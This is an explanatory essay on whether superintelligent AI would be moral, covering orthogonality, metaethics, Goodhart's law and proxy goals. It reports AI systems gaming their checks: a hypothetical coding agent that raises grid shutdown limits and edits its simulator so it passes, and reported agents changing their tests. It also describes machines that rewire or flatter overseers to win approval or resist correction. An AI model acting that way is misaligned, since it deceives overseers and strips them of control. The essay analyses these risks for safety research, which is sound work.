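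Even the paperclip goal would leave the machine with something to learn, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips only 20 nanometres long. It also doesn't specify whether a paperclip counts if it will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. A machine that considered why its makers wanted paperclips would realise that they wanted useful ones. Refining the goal this way would also avoid Hume's dilemma, because coherence is a standard for improving a goal without being a goal itself.

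The third step relies on Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Bostrom replied that such a man could still be very intelligent, because he might be excellent at getting what he wants. But the philosopher Sharon Street described a woman with the same indifference, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel it, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks someone in such conflict with herself is failing even at getting what she wants.

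The fifth step is the weakest. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want somebody to take over the family firm. When she grows up and learns this, she can understand their goal completely without sharing it. Petersen could answer that the daughter already has other goals, while his machine is still working out what its goal is. Even so, its makers' wishes might be only one of many things it could fit its goal around. And when people's goals conflict, the demand for coherence doesn't determine whose the machine should give up. The machine could make the world's goals cohere by ignoring a minority.

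Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because small doubts add up in an argument with so many steps. He also admits that the argument doesn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making as many objects as possible with one precise shape and alloy.

### Would moral knowledge motivate it?

Dung also discusses an argument from Olle Häggström, who suggested in 2018 that three views in metaethics, the study of what morality is, would together make a superintelligence moral:

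1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

The premises are not eccentric. Dung gives these figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, for those who specialise in metaethics:

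| View | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

Häggström's argument needs both moral realism and internalism to be true. If opinions on the two were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). The real figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. So most specialists probably reject at least one premise, although majority opinion can't settle whether they are right.

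Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can be stronger. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and even if its moral judgements did motivate it, its desire for paperclips might be stronger. If practical rationality includes caring about what is right, the question is again whether Kant was correct that every rational being must care about it.

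Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism gives us no reassurance about superintelligence. Critics of internalism often appeal to amoralists, people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics and give excellent advice. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but says that when he calls lying wrong, he isn't sincerely making a moral judgement. Perhaps he only means that lying is what other people call "wrong". A superintelligence could be like this too. If it told us that killing was wrong and then killed us, internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said.

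Häggström could reply that such a machine doesn't really know what is right, so it isn't better than us in every domain and isn't a superintelligence. That would preserve his conclusion, but only by changing what counts as a superintelligence. We would still have to worry about machines that were superhuman at everything except sincere moral judgement.

A machine that made no sincere moral judgements could still predict which acts people would sincerely condemn. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, can similarly predict exactly which objects other people will call red, though she has never seen red. The machine could use its predictions to cooperate with us or to deceive us. So Dung's reply succeeds against the claim that internalism guarantees a moral machine, but it leaves open how often machines with excellent moral understanding would not care about acting morally.

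### Machines that learn from human writing

The paperclip maximiser dates from before large language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong", since that is what people write. If asked to design a very efficient paperclip factory, it won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

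Heylighen also thinks that intelligence couldn't work without many values to guide it, because of the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the few relevant possibilities from an endless number of irrelevant ones. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove everything that might get in its way would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and if it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have to deal with rust. No computer could check all the combinations. People cope because their many values and instincts rule out most options before they think about them.

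This argument shows that an intelligent machine needs a good sense of what is relevant, but not that it needs a good sense of what is right. A skilled embezzler faces as many possibilities as an honest accountant, and he isn't paralysed by them. Heylighen's point about human text is stronger, and it makes paperclip maximisers look like an unlikely result of current methods. But developers keep training models after the models have learned from text, and this further training can change what the models do.

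A model that absorbs our values will also absorb our mistakes. A model trained on the books and newspapers of a slave-owning society would probably complete sentences about slavery the way slave owners did. Learning what people approve of is a good way to become decent by their standards, but it doesn't correct those standards where they are wrong.

Sekatskaya is less confident that machines will be good, even if moral realism is true. She points out that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since anyone who is free to do the right thing can also do the wrong one. She also asks why a machine that had learned human values would keep them once it could rewrite itself. In answer, she imagines a pill that would stop you caring about babies and might even make you enjoy killing them. You would refuse to take it, even for a reward, because you care about babies now. Similarly,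 a machine that truly cared about people would refuse to delete that concern. Sekatskaya thinks this would happen only if people stopped controlling such machines by force and gave them rights, because otherwise the machines would only pretend to share our values.

The pill example applies the reasoning in Dung's paperclip argument to good goals. An agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now, so an agent with good goals would protect them just as one with bad goals would. An agent whose goals were nearly right would also protect them, including their errors. A machine that had learned the values of 1800 might reject an argument for freeing slaves for the same reason it would refuse the pill.

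The best hope may be a machine that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish this from wanting particular things you believe are right, such as helping the poor. Someone who wants to do what is right will change her behaviour if she learns that something else matters more, but someone who only wants to help the poor won't. Even Hume could accept that reasoning would improve such a machine's behaviour, since the machine would already want to do what is right and moral knowledge would help it do so. But reasoning wouldn't have given it that desire, so people would have to build it in or be lucky enough to get it by chance.

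### If it knew what was right and wanted to do it

Even if we were lucky enough to get a superintelligence that found out what is right and acted on it, people might still find it hard to live with. Sekatskaya notes that if a moral machine discovered that its designers had given it a mistaken list of values, it would have a duty to disobey them. The designers might not be able to tell whether its disobedience came from moral insight or a fault.

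People might also understand the machine's reasons and still not want to follow them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine you are about to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer be able to justify giving your partner's interests special importance, and would spend the money on somebody else. Most people would still buy the present, and it isn't obvious that they would be making a mistake.

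Suppose a superintelligence runs Ruth's local hospital and has one dose of a drug. The whole dose would save her father, or it could be split to save two strangers. If every life counts equally, the machine should treat the strangers, and we can suppose this is the right decision for a hospital, which should treat its patients alike. Ruth may still have good reason to plead for her father or try to get the decision reversed, because a daughter doesn't have to see her father as just another patient. The machine and Ruth could therefore both be doing what they ought to do while working against each other.

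A strict utilitarian would deny this and say that Ruth ought to accept the decision. Even then, her love for her father would give her another kind of reason to resist it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral reasons always outweigh reasons like that. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Sidgwick called the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental", and he couldn't see how to prove that a rational person had to ignore it when choosing her ultimate end.

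Dung suggests in a footnote that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist a machine that brought it about. This follows if "morally good" means that morality requires all of us to go along with extinction, but not if it only means that the world would be better, counted impartially. Suppose replacing eight billion people with a larger number of happier beings would make the world better in that sense. As Williams argued about George, what each person ought to do doesn't depend only on which outcome has the best total. Ruth could agree that the new world would contain more happiness and still have good reason to defend her family against the machine trying to create it.

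## Could greater intelligence make the gap wider?

A machine designed to maximize happiness would at least have a valuable goal, but developers usually have to settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Ruth used one when she decided to take whichever job left her with more money at the end of the year. Money is a fair guide to how well her life will go when she is only comparing Leeds with London. But a machine that applied her rule to every job on Earth might tell her to keep the books for an arms smuggler. Its reasoning would be as valid as hers, but its advice would be worse because it was better at finding the job that left her with the most money.

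### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

The mildest form of the problem arises whenever someone chooses by an imperfect measure. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player. We can model this by writing

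score = true value + error

Suppose the values and errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the scores, so on average an option is worth half of what it scores. If a machine picks the option with the highest score, the averages are

| Options searched | Score of its choice | True value of its choice | True value of the best option |
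|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The longer search is worthwhile because it improves the machine's choice from 1.1 to 2.3, but it also widens the gap. The score is now too high by 2.3 instead of 1.1, and the choice falls almost a full point short of the best option instead of about half a point.

Searching also has diminishing returns. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that when the number of options N is large, the gain in score grows in proportion to √(2 ln N). Doubling the gain from searching 1,000 options therefore requires searching roughly a trillion.

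A good reasoner can correct for the exaggeration by halving every score. This doesn't change which option comes first, but a correction of this kind can when some scores are more reliable than others. If one option scores 3 with an error variance of 3, its expected value is 0.75. An option that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so it is better.

A more intelligent machine might also measure value more accurately. If it cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the best of 1,000 options would score about 3.6 and be worth about 2.9. The score would be about 0.7 too high, a smaller error than with ten options and the cruder measure. So in this model, intelligence widens the gap if the machine uses it only to search, but can narrow it if the machine also uses it to work out what is valuable.

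### When more searching makes things worse

Now suppose that one option in 10,000 has a fault that adds an enormous amount to its score and nothing to its value. The faults vary so much in size that, whenever any faulty options are present, the one with the largest fault wins.

| Options searched | Chance that at least one is faulty | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
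| 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

At first, the machine makes better choices as it searches more options. Then it starts finding the faults, and by 100,000 options its choice is no better on average than a random one. A test on 100 options would show few signs of trouble.

Errors are "heavy-tailed" if extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can have the same effect as the faults. If the errors are independent of the true values, and extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, then searching for higher scores eventually produces options worth no more than average. This is because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from an extreme error than from a very good option. If extreme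 errors are rare enough, and there is no limit on how good an option can be, searching for higher scores keeps producing better results.

Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a chatbot during training for straying too far from its original behaviour. But the chatbot could behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an answer with an enormous score. Its average score would then be high and its penalty small, even though it would be no more useful than before.

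The outcome can be even worse if errors are largest where value is lowest. A fraudulent firm can offer Ruth the highest salary because it never means to pay her. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a mathematical example, which they call "strong" Goodhart, in which the true value of the chosen options falls towards the lowest possible value as the score rises. In the "benign" version, which covers many cases with normally distributed errors, the chosen options still get better as the score rises, but the score becomes a poor guide to which of the top options is best. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also finds that optimising a proxy goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values.

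We don't know how often real errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that predict how much people will like an answer. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most of the tests, though one was ambiguous. That is mildly reassuring about those two programs, but the errors of a system that acts in the world could be distributed very differently.

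### Goals that leave something out

Ruth's rule about money isn't just inaccurate, because it also leaves out her father. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about such goals. Their main assumptions are roughly these:

1. People value several things and always prefer more of each.
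2. The machine's goal mentions only some of them.
3. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.
4. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
5. At least one of the things left out can fall very low.

If a machine keeps optimising such a goal, it eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. The loss can be as large as you like if the neglected thing can fall far enough. This happens whichever things the goal mentions and whatever method the machine uses. Without the fourth assumption, a machine could pursue some incomplete goals to the limit and not cause such a loss.

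Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is especially hard to measure, and the designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the website starts with low revenue and a happy community:

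| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine's score rises throughout. True utility also rises at first, because the website had too little revenue, but it ends up lower than it started. The designers would have been better off with a weaker machine that stalled halfway.

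In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this worry to goals that judge a machine only by the outcomes it produces. They imagine a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, in charge of an electricity grid. Its goal rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes safety simulations. Most power cuts happen when a dangerous sensor reading makes the grid shut itself down, so the agent raises the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then edits the simulator so its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be fairly safe because it couldn't get its changes accepted.

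The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but a capable agent could look for others. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a safe goal has to contain a huge amount of information about what people want. A full description of one acceptable future might take terabytes. The agent can't be sure of reaching that future, so it also needs a list of alternatives, perhaps millions or billions.

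Marklund and colleagues' basic proof assumes that the agent can't use the value of one outcome to infer the value of any other. Human values are very different, because someone who learns that people hated Monday's blackout can guess how they will feel about one on Tuesday. They also consider an agent that can generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and argue that the problem remains. However, they leave other kinds of generalisation for future work, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at generalising. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against fixed lists of outcomes, but a weaker one against machines that have learned what people tend to care about.

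### Do better AI systems make fewer mistakes of this kind?

In the early experiments, developers trained chatbots to score well with a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that because informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the chatbot then writes longer answers that are no better. According to Kwa and colleagues, too much training in these experiments eventually made the answers worse. The 2022 paper also warned that its results might not hold for systems clever enough to manipulate their own scores. Marklund and colleagues note that by 2026 there were reports of coding agents changing the tests meant to check their work.

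Optimising a score doesn't always produce cheating. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes an automatic search for better rules to guide an AI agent. In one environment, a program checked exactly whether the agent had completed its task. The useful rules were for the agent to stop repeating actions that led nowhere and to check that it was ready before taking a step. They also helped with new types of task. In another environment, where the score was easier to exploit, the search found no rule worth adopting. An exact check leaves little room for error in the score, but nobody has an exact check for whether Ruth's life is going well.

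More capable systems can also spend longer reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning would make the answers worse. They asked nine models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but each question also contained one to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or computer code. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with each type of distraction.

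With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all, and 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the distractions were computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five mathematical distractions and the model chose how long to reason. A model that chooses how long to reason might reason longer because it is already confused, so the extra reasoning might not cause the mistake. But Claude Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

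The models' reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions, apparently to use everything in the question. Their errors came from giving weight to irrelevant details, rather than from small doubts adding up, as can happen in long arguments. The students in Wilson and Schooler's study may also have given weight to irrelevant details when they analysed their jam.

Gema and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause trouble, and the results varied. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate on the questions containing code as it reasoned longer, at least when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. In another task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading statistical patterns, but giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. All nine models are now old,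 so their successors may not fail in these ways, but the experiment does show that longer reasoning isn't always better.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Suppose the right dose of a drug for Ruth's father is 10 milligrams. One machine always recommends 13, while another recommends 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both machines, but the errors are of different kinds. We can separate them with the formula

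error = bias² + variance

The first machine has a bias of 3 and no variance. The second has a variance of 9 and no bias, because its average recommendation is 10. Averaging many answers would give the right dose with the second machine but wouldn't help with the first.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. The researchers usually gave models each task at least 30 times, with tasks including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Across the tasks, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

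Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

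This gives some support to the hope that more capable models will better understand what people want from them. It also makes a single-minded pursuit of the wrong goal look less likely, although an erratic machine could still cause a terrible accident. Combining several answers made one model's errors less erratic, but averaging can't correct a wrong dose that a machine has already given.

However, these tests had clear targets that matched what the researchers wanted. Suppose the doctors treating Ruth's father had mistakenly programmed the machine to treat 13 milligrams as the right dose. A more capable machine would then recommend that dose more reliably. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that badly specified goals could become the main source of error as models get better at reaching their targets.

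### Would a clever machine notice?

In 2012 the writer Gary Marcus imagined a computer that was programmed to maximise human pleasure and put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that a superintelligence would never do this:

1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning could be wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors and it often has to cut its searches short.
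2. If people protested violently against the drip, this would be overwhelming evidence that its plan came from such an error.
3. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they weren't.
4. A machine that tolerated such a huge contradiction would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, so it would never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore calls the assumption in the third step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks stories about machines with disastrous goals rely on it, including Muehlhauser and Helm's story of the all-powerful genie. In his view, a machine that discovered the contradiction in its design would recommend fixing it. He also quotes Bill Hibbard's earlier objection to an example from Yudkowsky, in which a machine fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because its programmers trained it to recognise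 human smiles. Hibbard asked how a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's essay, gives the usual reply. The machine could listen to the protests, change its beliefs and correctly conclude that its programmers had made a mistake. But if its goal is to maximise pleasure, learning that they wanted something else gives it no reason to stop. This is the orthogonality thesis applied to one case. The machine can believe without contradiction that people hate the plan and that the plan produces the most pleasure.

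Ruth's own profession is a good example. A clever accountant can know exactly what Parliament meant by a tax relief and still use a loophole in it to save a client money. Understanding the law better helps her find more loopholes. Telling her that Parliament hadn't intended this probably wouldn't stop her, because she already knows.

Loosemore answers that a machine that knowingly carried out absurd plans would be too unreliable to become dangerous. This is reasonable for machines that behave absurdly from the start, because their developers would notice and correct them. But a bad proxy can work well until the machine is powerful enough to reach extreme cases, like the faulty options that a search of 100 is unlikely to find.

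Loosemore is right that designers don't have to build such a machine. They could make it check its plans with people and give those checks priority over everything else. Yudkowsky objected that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't check with them first. That is a good question if the machine's goal is to get real permission, but it doesn't help if the goal is only to register the word "yes".

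Loosemore also favours machines that balance many weak constraints over machines that deduce everything from one explicit goal. Today's language models are somewhat closer to his preferred design, since they are neural networks and no programmer wrote out their values as a list of rules. As Heylighen pointed out, they already act on many unstated assumptions, such as that people should not be made into paperclips. But developers still train them to achieve high scores, so the choice of score matters.

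### Machines that doubt their goals

Another approach is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that a protest is evidence about its goal. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10% chance of being a mistake that would cost them 50. If it can ask them first, and they would correctly reject a bad plan, then

EU(act at once) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

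EU(ask first) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

I. J. Good's theorem about free information implies that the machine should ask. If it were certain the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking, and if people might refuse, it would have a reason not to ask.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports letting people correct the machine as it works. If they can regularly update its goal to include whatever matters most at the time, the machine can keep making things better until no update would help. This requires that the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its goal. Another remedy is to forbid the machine to affect anything its goal leaves out. That would be safe in the model, but it is hard in practice because nobody has a complete list of those things.

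Uncertainty only helps if the machine is considering the right possibilities. Suppose it thinks people want either the most pleasure or the longest lives possible. When they complain about the dopamine drip, it may conclude that they want longer lives and lock them up for their own safety. If they objected to being locked up, it would only consider the drip again.

People's approval is also a proxy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbots that flattered them, and a very persuasive machine could get people to approve almost anything. The machine would therefore have to seek people's honest and informed opinion, which is much harder to measure than whether they approve.

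### Stopping at "good enough"

Designers could instead tell the machine to stop searching for the best option, like the satisficers who took the first job that was good enough. In the example with one faulty option in 10,000, suppose the machine picks at random from the options that score above 2. Only about one in 800 of these is faulty, however many options there are, and the average choice is worth about 1.3. If the designers raise the threshold to 6, about 90% of the options above it are faulty and the average value falls to 0.3.

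The random choice is important because a rule that only requires a score above 2 doesn't stop the machine from choosing an option that scores a million. The machine might even choose that option over lower-scoring ones, to be certain of passing.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called "Goldilocks' Law". Under fairly weak conditions, even a little information about what people want is enough to specify a goal that improves things, provided that designers limit how hard the machine pursues it. Developers already do this when they stop training early or keep a model close to its original behaviour.

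The limit can make the outcome worse. In the same example, the cautious machine averages 1.3, while a machine that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 options would average 2.1. If that machine searched 10,000 options, it would average only 1.0. Designers who didn't know how common the faults were couldn't tell from the scores which situation they were in, because the scores would go up either way.
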